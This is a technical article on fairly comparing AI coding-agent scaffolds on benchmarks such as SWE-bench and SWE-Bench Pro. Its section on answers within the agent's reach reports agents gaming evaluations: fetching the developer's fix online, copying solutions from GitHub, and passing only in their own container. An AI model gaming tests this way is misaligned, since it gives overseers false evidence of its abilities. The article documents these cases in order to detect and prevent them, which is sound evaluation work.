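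Comparing the outcomes of individual tasks is a stricter check than comparing totals. With 500 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, about 65 tasks should change outcome between identical runs, and more than about 80 would be unusual. If 120 tasks flip while the total stays at 70.0%, the two runs probably didn't use the same agent. This check requires the original researchers to publish their results for each task.

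Confirming a conclusion with other tools, unlike repeating a comparison, doesn't require matching versions. Liu and Han used different models and tasks from Dan and colleagues, but both teams found that switching between established coding scaffolds usually changes the score very little, with an occasional large exception. Their agreement is better evidence for this conclusion than an exact repeat of either study would be, because a repeat would share any peculiarities of the original models or tasks.

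The two studies are not fully independent, though. Both used Harbor 0.22.0, mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 and nearly the same release of OpenCode, so a fault in one of these programs could have affected both studies. Version lists show such overlaps, which makes them useful even to readers who don't plan to run the code.

### Does a pinned release put a newer model at a disadvantage?

A pinned release keeps its old bugs and lacks features that a newer model may need. For example, SWE-agent 0.6.1 fixed a bug that had prevented the agent from editing any file that already contained linter errors. In a comparison pinned to an earlier release, those failures would still have counted against every model.

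Aider's package page still recommends models from early 2025. An August 2025 release added support for GPT-5 and updated LiteLLM to exactly 1.75.0. Exact pins like this make Aider easier to reproduce than a scaffold with open version ranges, but a library version older than a model may not support that model's reasoning settings.

Always using the newest release avoids the handicap, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones because the scaffold and the model change together. It is better to run the old pinned release and a current one, also pinned, side by side. In OpenHands, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4 in V0 but higher in V1. Someone who kept only V0 would have concluded that the newer model was worse. Comparing Sonnet 4 in V0 with Sonnet 4.5 in V1 would have shown a gain, but not that it depended on the new scaffold.

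Running two models in two scaffold releases, twice each, takes 4,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and should detect differences of about five points. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, running the new model in both releases shows how much the old release lowers its score. If the old release can't run the new model, running the old model in both releases shows whether the update alone changes its score.

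Updating only LiteLLM in an old release may be the only way to connect a new model to it. The result is a different program from both the old release and the new one, so it needs its own lock file and its own row in the table.

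## What in the test setup can look like a difference between scaffolds?

Pinning every part of a test makes the result repeatable, along with any fault in the setup. If a fault causes more failed tasks for one scaffold than for another, every rerun will show the same false difference, and averaging over more runs will only make it look more certain. The connection between scaffold and benchmark can produce a very large error of this kind.

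### The adapter

When Zheng and colleagues replaced a bare adapter with a full one, OpenClaw's resolve rate with GLM 5.1 rose from 19.3% to 71.2%. The bare adapter required the model to write out its repair as a patch for the grader. With the full one, the model edited the project's files using OpenClaw's tools, and the benchmark's own program produced the patch from the edited repository.

A patch has to give the right line numbers and quote the surrounding code exactly, and models often get these details wrong. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches from the bare adapter, compared with under 1.5% from the full one. About 62% of the bare adapter's remaining patches passed. If the patches the grader couldn't apply had passed at the same rate, the bare adapter would have scored about 62% overall, so formatting probably accounts for about 43 points of the 52-point gap between the adapters.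 OpenClaw finished second of the seven scaffolds in the study, but with the bare adapter it would have finished far behind the other six.

An adapter has to start the scaffold in the task's container, give it the issue, wait until it finishes or runs out of time, and collect the patch. In Zheng and colleagues' design, one shared program does most of this for every scaffold. It resets the repository, writes the prompt, extracts the patch and sends it to the grader. Each scaffold needs only five functions, including one that creates an agent and one that sends it the task. The shared program collects the patch even if the scaffold crashes. It does not change the scaffold's system prompt, tools or stopping rule, because those are part of what the comparison tests.

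The code specific to one scaffold can still be wrong. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes one such fault in OpenHands 0.50. SWE-bench installs each project from a folder called `/testbed`, but OpenHands copied the files to `/workspace` and worked there without reinstalling the project. The tests therefore ran the old code, however good the repair was. Giving the developer's fix straight to the grader might not reveal this fault, because the fix never goes through the scaffold's folder, so a tester should also send a known fix through the scaffold itself.

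The connection to the model can also favour one scaffold. Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which might lower its scores. Liu and Han checked this by running Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface in all three scaffolds. Claude Code's lead was still no more than a couple of points, so the layer is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage.

### Limits that fall unevenly

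Zheng and colleagues set a limit of 300 turns "where supported" and gave every scaffold an hour per task, so a scaffold that didn't support a turn limit could continue until the hour was up. OpenCode also ran without a turn limit in Vats and Golev's comparison.

Even the same step limit can allow one scaffold more model calls than another. Liu and Han limited all three scaffolds to 300 steps, but the limit covered only the main conversation. If a scaffold started a subagent (a helper with its own conversation), the subagent's model calls did not count toward the limit.

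Time limits are also hard to equalise. On Liu and Han's own server, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds, because of how Claude Code used the server's cache. They therefore generally gave it twice as much time with the two Qwen models. The gap was wider for Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks, where OpenCode had 96 minutes and Claude Code had ten hours. Over two runs, 12 of OpenCode's attempts ran out of time. When Liu and Han repeated both runs with a ten-hour limit, none did, but the number of tasks OpenCode solved rose only from 31 to 32 of 89 scored attempts.

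A tight limit can create a gap even when it is the same for everyone. Liu and Han took their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, in which the three scaffolds had practically tied, and rescored it, counting any attempt that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No token limit | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
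| Limit of 7,900 output tokens | 53.5% | 49.2% | 33.7% |

The limit turned a tie into a 20-point gap. The second row mostly measures how much each agent writes, which matters to someone with a fixed budget but isn't a difference in what the agents can solve. Liu and Han applied the limit only after the runs, so an agent working under a real limit might behave differently.

Time limits matter most for weak agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench timed out more often than they gave a wrong answer. Grading the unfinished work helps a little, since 11.8% of the timed-out runs that were graded passed.

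### OpenCode and the cut-off replies

It can be hard to tell whether a limit caused a scaffold's lower score. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points. In 34 of its attempts, the run ended when a reply reached the 32,000-token cap, and 32 of those attempts left the repository unchanged. Claude Code had the same cap and hit it in 52 attempts on the easier tasks, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue, so only one attempt ended there. The longest step in mini-SWE-agent was only 13,000 tokens, well below the other two scaffolds' cap.

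If those 34 attempts had passed at the same rate as OpenCode's attempts without a cut-off (76%), OpenCode would have solved about 25 more tasks and scored 5.6 points higher. The cut-offs probably lowered its score by less than that, because a model is likely to reason longest on tasks it finds hard.

When Liu and Han raised the cap on the affected tasks, OpenCode solved more of them (p = 0.076). On 41 tasks, they also gave it the prompt that Claude Code uses to continue, and its average pass rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29).

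Neither result is statistically significant, but neither rules out an effect of the cap. In the second test, the new prompt was used in only 15% of attempts, although 33 of the 41 original attempts had hit the cap. Cut-offs seem to affect different tasks in each run, so a retest on tasks chosen for past cut-offs will contain few new cut-offs and has little chance of showing how much a larger cap helps. Rerunning all 445 tasks with both caps would be a better test.

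### Whose loss is it?

Liu and Han count the cut-off attempts as OpenCode's own failures because how an agent handles a limit is part of what the scaffold provides. That seems right for OpenCode with its default settings. Its default cap was also 32,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a developer who changed nothing could fail tasks for the same reason. But anyone can raise the cap, so the result is weak evidence that OpenCode's tools or prompts work poorly with Qwen3.8-27B.

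To tell whether a failure comes from the scaffold or the test setup, it helps to ask whether a developer using the scaffold normally would run into the same failure. A developer would run into it when mini-SWE-agent overflows the context window, so that failure belongs to the scaffold. If a bare adapter corrupts a patch, the fault lies in the test setup, because in normal use the scaffold would have edited the files directly. The tester should fix such a fault and rerun the tasks.

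*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, similarly excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory.

Excluding attempts can create a new bias if the faults affect one scaffold more than another. *TerminalWorld* (2026) found that some task images couldn't install the software that outside scaffolds needed. Terminus-2, the scaffold built into the test program, needed only a shell and was unaffected. Suppose scaffold A runs on all 100 tasks and solves 60, three of them among ten tasks where scaffold B can't be installed. B solves 55 of the other 90. There are then three ways to compare them:

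| How the ten tasks count | A | B | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| As failures for B | 60.0% | 55.0% | A, by 5.0 points |
| Left out for B only | 60.0% | 61.1% | B, by 1.1 points |
| Left out for both | 63.3% | 61.1% | A, by 2.2 points |

The last row is the fairest comparison of how well the two solve tasks, though a user with old systems would also want to know about the ten failed installations. The comparison in the middle row is a common mistake when scores come from different publishers. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Infrastructure errors removed a much larger share, about 27% of all attempts, in the Terminal-Bench data behind *Benchmarks as Software*.

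### Answers within the agent's reach

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the developer's fix is usually online. In the early runs that Liu and Han discarded, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 71% of attempts, and Claude models in 4 of 445. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

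Dan and colleagues found a similar problem in the first version of SWE-Bench Pro. One leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once they blocked GitHub. The 114 lost tasks are 16% of the benchmark, which is larger than most of the differences between scaffolds in controlled tests.

Open internet access can favour some scaffolds, because some offer a web search tool and others only a shell. Blocking the container's connection may not be enough, since some scaffolds run their web tools on outside servers. Dan and colleagues also disabled those tools and let the container contact only the model.

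The answer can also be inside the task's container image. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their images still contained the project's later history, including the fix. They ran eight models in OpenClaw on 300 tasks before and after removing that history. No model's score rose. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. With one run before and one after, the 2.0-point loss could be chance, but the 8.0-point loss almost certainly isn't.

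Some agents got credit without solving the task or looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found attempts that passed when the grader ran in the container the agent used, but failed in a fresh container. They now save each agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a clean copy of the image and run the tests there. They also inspect patches and trajectories, because a clean container can't catch everything. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a collection of shared adapters, warns that the inflated scores look plausible and that the usual check with the developer's fix doesn't expose them.

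Dan and colleagues' comparison of mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode lacked the clean-container protection, because they graded those attempts once, in the agent's own container. They blocked the network, and nothing suggests that one scaffold gained more than the others, but grading in the agent's container is a reason for some caution about the smallest gaps.

Cutting off the network can also break some of a scaffold's tools. Two of OpenCode's tools fail offline unless a search program is already installed. Liu and Han installed it, but they also tested OpenCode without it and found no consistent effect. Without the program, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hardest tasks, but Qwen3.8-27B scored about two points higher on the easier ones.

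### Machines and graders

Memory alone can change a score by several points. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources listed for the task. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

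Up to three times the listed amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical modelling task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code, while a model that codes the mathematics itself can still succeed.

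The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory, over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Gorinova and colleagues also say that the company AI21 found, over more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, that container allocations change the pass rate. AI21's own post doesn't show this, so Anthropic's experiment is the better evidence.

Anthropic's results show that two scaffolds could differ by several points just because they were tested on different machines. They don't establish that memory limits hurt some scaffolds more than others, because Anthropic kept the scaffold fixed. Anthropic advises treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match. It also recommends guaranteeing each container a fixed amount of memory and stopping the container only if it reaches a clearly higher limit. That limit should be set so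 that scores at the two memory levels differ by no more than chance. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. The remaining errors were mostly model refusals and replies that exceeded the output limit.

Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model service gets slower when it is busy, though it hasn't measured this formally. Testing one scaffold in the morning and the other at night could therefore produce a small false difference. Alternating runs of the two scaffolds avoids this.

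A scaffold can also interfere with the grader. Pi and OpenCode brought their own version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grader used a different one. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's version, and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted all 13 as failures. These crashes happened in the comparison that ran the grader in the agent's own container, and grading in a clean container would probably have prevented them.

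Only thirteen attempts out of thousands were affected, but five of them were Kimi K3's in Pi and two were Kimi K3's in OpenCode. If all seven would otherwise have passed, the gap between these two agents would shrink from 11 tasks to 8, and its p-value would rise from 0.03 to above 0.05.

The rules for retrying failed attempts can matter too. Dan and colleagues retried an attempt once if it ran out of time or an infrastructure fault stopped it before it had passed. They applied this rule to every agent, but a scaffold that often runs out of time gets more retries.

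### Faulty tasks

Tasks can be wrong even when the adapter is sound and the machines are equal. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 66%. This share is more than twice OpenAI's estimate that about 30% were broken, partly because many of the repairs were small additions or changes to how the tests run.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
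|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fault in the grader or container | 228 | 19 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct solutions fail |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct solutions fail |
| Instruction reveals part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete solutions pass |
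| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction didn't say what to report if an application's name was unreadable. Some agents sensibly used the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No agent had solved the task with the original instruction. Once the instruction included the missing detail, all five agents that Dan and colleagues tested solved it.

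Their engineers changed instructions to state what the tests required, but didn't rewrite tests to suit an instruction. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the developer's fix, then had to solve the task from the revised instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed.

Tasks whose tests reject every solution make scaffolds look more alike. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks have this fault, a 10-point lead on the other tasks shrinks to 7 points overall, and the tester needs about 1.4 times as many runs to detect it. Other faults make results depend on luck, such as when the agent has to guess a name that appears only in the tests.

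A fault in the test setup is most likely to create a false difference between scaffolds when its effect depends on how an agent works. The old SWE-Bench Pro grader couldn't handle edits to certain test files, so a scaffold whose prompt encourages the model to update the project's tests would lose more tasks than one whose prompt forbids it. Tests that cover only part of the change have the opposite bias, because they give an agent that stops early as much credit as one that finishes the job.

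The Centre for Software Excellence recommends checking a benchmark with the developers' own fixes and with an empty change, as Dan and colleagues did, before testing any agent. Over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, the developers' fixes passed an average of 492.8 of the 500 tasks, and seven tasks failed every time. On FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 feature requests, the fixes initially passed only 37.3% of tasks. A first round of repairs to the test environment raised that to 83.3%, and GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. A team that tested one scaffold before these repairs and another afterwards could have wrongly credited the 19-point gain to the second scaffold.

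Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to prevent such mistakes. The first number changes when the tasks, prompts or resources change, so every agent has to run again. The second changes when only the grading changes, so testers can regrade their saved work. If only the third number changes, the old scores remain valid.

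## Should tools be compared in one common setup or as they ship?

Even with a sound adapter and equal machines, a tester has to decide what to hold fixed. There are four main designs, and each answers a different question:

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Many models in one scaffold | Which model works best in this scaffold? |
| Many scaffolds with one model | Which scaffold works best with this model? |
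| Every model in every scaffold | Does the best scaffold depend on the model? |
| Finished products as sold | Which product does best with the settings its maker chose? |

### The case for and against each design

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in one scaffold, so that every model gets the same prompts and tools. Vals AI, an evaluation company, used a minimal bash-only scaffold because AI developers report scores from different setups. The main objection is that a common scaffold may suit some models better than others.

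The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found good evidence of this on SWE-Bench Pro. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model runs in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal. As a check, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, all at extra-high effort:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

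Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, close to the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. It leads GPT-5.4 by 0.9 points when both run in Terminus-2 but trails by 3.3 if GPT-5.4 runs in Codex. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better. The smaller models score 12 and 15 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, far more than chance would explain, so a Terminus-2 ranking badly underrates them for anyone who would use them in Codex. But the developer's own scaffold isn't always better. On a drug-discovery benchmark, Scale Labs lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 65.4% in Codex.

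Running many scaffolds with one model is useful to a developer who has already chosen that model. But the results may not hold for another model. OpenCode lost by eight points with one model and led by fourteen with another.

Only testing every model in every scaffold reveals such an interaction, but this takes many more attempts, and equal limits can put some scaffolds at a disadvantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave each model the same token budget in every scaffold, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens than METR's own scaffolds, so METR also plotted each agent's score at different token amounts, counting unfinished runs as failures, to show whether the ranking depends on the limit. Vats and Golev instead left turn limits unequal because they consider the controls a scaffold offers to be part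 of the scaffold.

Testing tools as they ship shows what a buyer would get. SWE-rebench, another benchmark of GitHub issues, runs Claude Code, Cursor and Junie this way and publishes the command-line options it uses. A product's score may reflect more than one model, though. In one round, Junie used Claude Opus 4.6 along with two GPT-4.1 models for summaries.

A product test, or any test that gives each model its best scaffold, rewards whoever tuned longest. Suppose a company tries ten equally good configurations and publishes the best score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. SWE-rebench objects to reporting only the best run for this reason. Tuning on the test tasks is worse. According to Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents, one team asked Scale AI not to publish the team's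 result of 570 out of 731 on SWE-Bench Pro. The team had written seven of the patches after failing the same tasks, and 371 entries contained traces of later public code or tests.

### Claude Opus 4.5: 45.9% or 55.4%?

Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the evaluator's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* confirms the lower figure, listing the model at 45.89% ± 3.6 points. The standard scaffold was SWE-agent.

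The higher figure is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, but Morph's current page lists 55.4% for a DeepSeek model, not for Claude Code. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists Claude Code with Opus 4.5 at 55.4% and labels the score self-reported. But the score CAIS attributes to Anthropic is 51.6%, so it isn't clear who reported the 55.4% or how they ran the test.

Other organisations have tested the same model on the benchmark's public tasks:

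| Scaffold | Source of the score | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---:|
| SWE-agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Not specified | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Unclear | 55.4% |

Augment Code was testing its own product, Auggie, against competitors. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, attributes Auggie's lead to better code search. But a lead of two percentage points on 731 tasks is only about one and a half times the chance error of a comparison between single runs. Joobandi also reports that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, though the percentages in the post imply about 12 and 15.

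If Augment's result is right, moving from SWE-agent to Claude Code adds about 4 points, not 9.5. Even that gap may partly reflect differences between the two organisations' test setups. CAIS, for instance, hid the repository's history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't look up the fix. Terminus-2 scored higher than Claude Code in these tests despite having no special tools, so the table is poor evidence that an elaborate scaffold helps this model.

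Opus 4.5's 45.9% can be compared with the scores of other models that Scale ran in SWE-agent under the same limits, but it shouldn't be compared with the top five rows of the same board, which used mini-SWE-agent. The turn limit also varied, with some rows capped at 50 turns and others at 250. If the 55.4% came from a documented test, a Claude Code user could use it to estimate results on similar tasks. Without such a test, it can't be used to measure what Claude Code adds.

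### How leaderboards choose

SWE-bench has two kinds of ranking. On the bash-only board, now the default view for SWE-bench Verified, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The maintainers run these tests themselves and publish the configuration and the scaffold's release number. Willison points out that the shared prompt makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds. The full board accepts almost any system. The SWE-bench team says this includes systems that make several attempts or review their own work. Runs that the team performed or checked are marked.

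Terminal-Bench is closer to an open competition between agents. Each row lists the scaffold, the model and the organisation behind the scaffold, and most rows include a margin of error. Version 2.1 also requires at least five attempts per task. In the results that Gorinova and colleagues reproduce for Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus 2, scores 62.9%, which provides a baseline for the other scaffolds. The columns they show don't include effort settings or scaffold versions.

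The Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes task-specific and generalist scaffolds. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists each row's scaffold and "primary model", a label that allows for agents that use more than one model. The listed costs don't include the discount for cached input, so agents with long histories look more expensive than they are.

The OpenHands Index compares models in a single scaffold, the OpenHands agent, on five kinds of work: fixing issues, building software from scratch, front-end development, writing tests and gathering information. A model that works badly with OpenHands will therefore rank low, even if it works well in other scaffolds.

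By default, Epoch AI runs models in a simple loop with a shell and a text editor, and reminds them of their remaining token budget after each turn. It also publishes separate results for Claude Code and Codex, which have a tool for checking token use. Because Epoch runs the tests itself, it can describe the setup without relying on submitters. This combination is probably the most useful for a reader choosing a model, since it shows how the model performs in a plain scaffold and in one that people actually use.

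A ranking that names each entry's scaffold still doesn't compare models alone if the scaffolds differ. The leading entries for SWE-Bench Pro V2 at Scale Labs state the model, scaffold and effort, but some use Claude Code and others use mini-SWE-agent. Scale also features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. This rule discourages tuning on the test but is hard to enforce when the tasks are public.

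### Two arguments for changing the rules

Two position papers from 2026 argue that current leaderboards give the model too much credit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, points out that the model and the scaffold produce every score together, but most published scores name only the model.

Zhang and colleagues take their second premise from control theory. A model sees only the context that the scaffold gives it and remembers nothing between calls. The scaffold therefore determines whether the agent keeps moving towards its goal, how quickly useful information drops out of the context, and how soon the model learns of an error. They conclude that no model upgrade can make up for missing feedback. The premise explains why a scaffold can matter, but the conclusion is too strong, because a capable model with a shell can reread a file or rerun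 a test. Fan and colleagues' largest model did better after they removed every tool except bash.

The main premise is that, on long tasks, changing the scaffold often changes the score at least as much as switching between similarly strong models. Part of the evidence is that Opus 4.5 appeared to score 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in Scale's standard scaffold, where the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another. But with Augment's result for Claude Code, the gain is only 3.9 points, which is smaller than the spread between models.

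The rest comes from their own test of three models in three purpose-built scaffolds. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. But six is the most reversals this design can produce, because any two models can change places in at most two of the three comparisons between scaffolds. With three equally good models, chance alone would produce six reversals nearly half the time.

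The two runs of each pairing also agreed suspiciously well, with totals that differed by at most one task out of 100 in all nine cases. At the 13% flip rate common elsewhere, that would happen in fewer than one study in ten thousand. Either these agents were exceptionally consistent or the runs weren't fully independent. Results for each task would help distinguish these explanations, and would also show whether the reversals are real.

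Liu and Han's reruns are strong evidence against the main premise for established coding scaffolds. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about as many tasks as rerunning the same agent did. They found the same pattern outside software repair. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

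The recommendation to disclose the scaffold doesn't depend on that premise, because Liu and Han also found exceptions of 8 to 14 points, and readers can't spot a possible exception on a leaderboard that doesn't name the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues want submitters to describe seven aspects of the scaffold, including its tools, context management and permissions. They would then allow models to be compared either in one shared scaffold or in a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds. They accept that users run the whole agent, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution.

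*Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader, three-part complaint, starting with the failure of benchmarks to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It calls for fuller version records and for every submission to include at least one test that changes something other than the model. This is a good idea, but the submitter would have to rerun the baseline too. With five attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks, such a test would reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

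They also object that tests derived from one developer's fix can reject equally good solutions. They recommend tests of behaviour that allow several designs, and cite a study in which 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the reference. This is a serious problem for judging how good agents are, but it probably matters less for comparing scaffolds, because Liu and Han found that a model edits nearly the same files whichever scaffold it uses.

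Finally, they argue that a single score doesn't show which component needs work, and that agents need something like the separate unit and integration tests used for ordinary software. OpenCode's losses with Qwen3.8-27B support this, because only the trajectories revealed the cut-off replies. But Fan and colleagues' tests with and without specialised tools showed that a component's value depends on the model, so component scores should also be reported with the model's name.

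### A design for 2,400 attempts

With 2,400 attempts, a team could test two models in three scaffolds, running each pairing twice on 200 tasks. Morph describes a similar experiment with only 64 tasks, in which a team at the research institute imec ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi with two open models. The scaffolds solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks with one model and 32, 33 and 32 with the other. These differences are far too small to rank the scaffolds.

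The larger design could compare mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider, with a fixed script in place of Aider's user. Each scaffold should keep its default prompts and tools, while the machines, network access, time limit and reasoning effort should be the same for all three. The team should draw the 200 tasks at random before any run and choose models that solve perhaps 40% to 80% of them, so that the scaffolds' scores have room to differ.

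At a flip rate of 13%, the difference between two scaffolds with one model has a standard error of 1.8 points. The table gives the true difference, in points, that each design would detect four times in five:

| Design | Attempts | Two scaffolds, one model | Two scaffolds, averaged over the models | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 models, 2 runs, 200 tasks | 2,400 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 2 models, 3 runs, 200 tasks | 3,600 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
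| 2 models, 2 runs, 300 tasks | 3,600 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 models, 2 runs, 200 tasks | 3,600 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 models, 2 runs, 500 tasks | 6,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The interaction column refers to how much the gap between two scaffolds changes from one model to another. The basic design would almost certainly detect a bad pairing like OpenCode's with Qwen3.8-27B, but it would usually miss the differences of one to three points that separate most established scaffolds. If the team treats all six comparisons between scaffolds as equally important and corrects for multiple comparisons, the detectable difference rises from 5.0 to about 6.3 points. If the team names one main comparison in advance, the detectable difference for that comparison stays at 5.0 points.

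If the scores are equal, the 90% interval will extend about 3 points either way. That would rule out a large difference with that model, but it wouldn't show that the scaffolds are equally good.

A third run and 100 extra tasks cost the same and reduce rerun noise equally. Extra tasks are usually the better choice because they also make the result depend less on which tasks the team happened to draw. A third run is better if the team cares about how reliably an agent solves the same task. Spending the money on a third model would give another chance to find an exception, but it wouldn't make any single pairing's score more precise. The team shouldn't cut the design to one run of 400 tasks, because measuring the flip rate requires a rerun. If that rate were already known, the single run would detect the same differences.

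### Reporting score and cost together

Each pairing in the basic design makes 400 attempts, and the cost per solved task has to include the failed ones. Suppose three agents produce these results:

| Agent | Solved | Resolve rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 280 | 70% | $0.60 | $0.86 |
| B | 268 | 67% | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| C | 80 | 20% | $0.05 | $0.25 |

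Agent C has the lowest cost per solved task but fails four tasks in five, so that cost should always be reported with the resolve rate. Agent A solves 12 more tasks than B for another $80, or $6.67 per additional success. But the 95% interval for the three-point gap between them runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points, so A's true resolve rate may be no higher than B's. On this evidence, B is the better choice unless a failure is very expensive.

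The team can get an interval for the cost by resampling the 200 tasks many times, keeping all attempts at a task together, and recalculating the score and cost each time. It should also publish the counts of cached input, uncached input and output tokens, along with the prices and their date, so others can update the costs when prices change.

Publishing the totals lets readers catch mistakes. Morph reports that each of imec's six agents cost between $9.00 and $45.00 for all 64 tasks, and between $12.90 and $26.00 per solved task. These figures can't both be right, because dividing each total by the number of solved tasks gives $0.29 to $1.41 per solved task.
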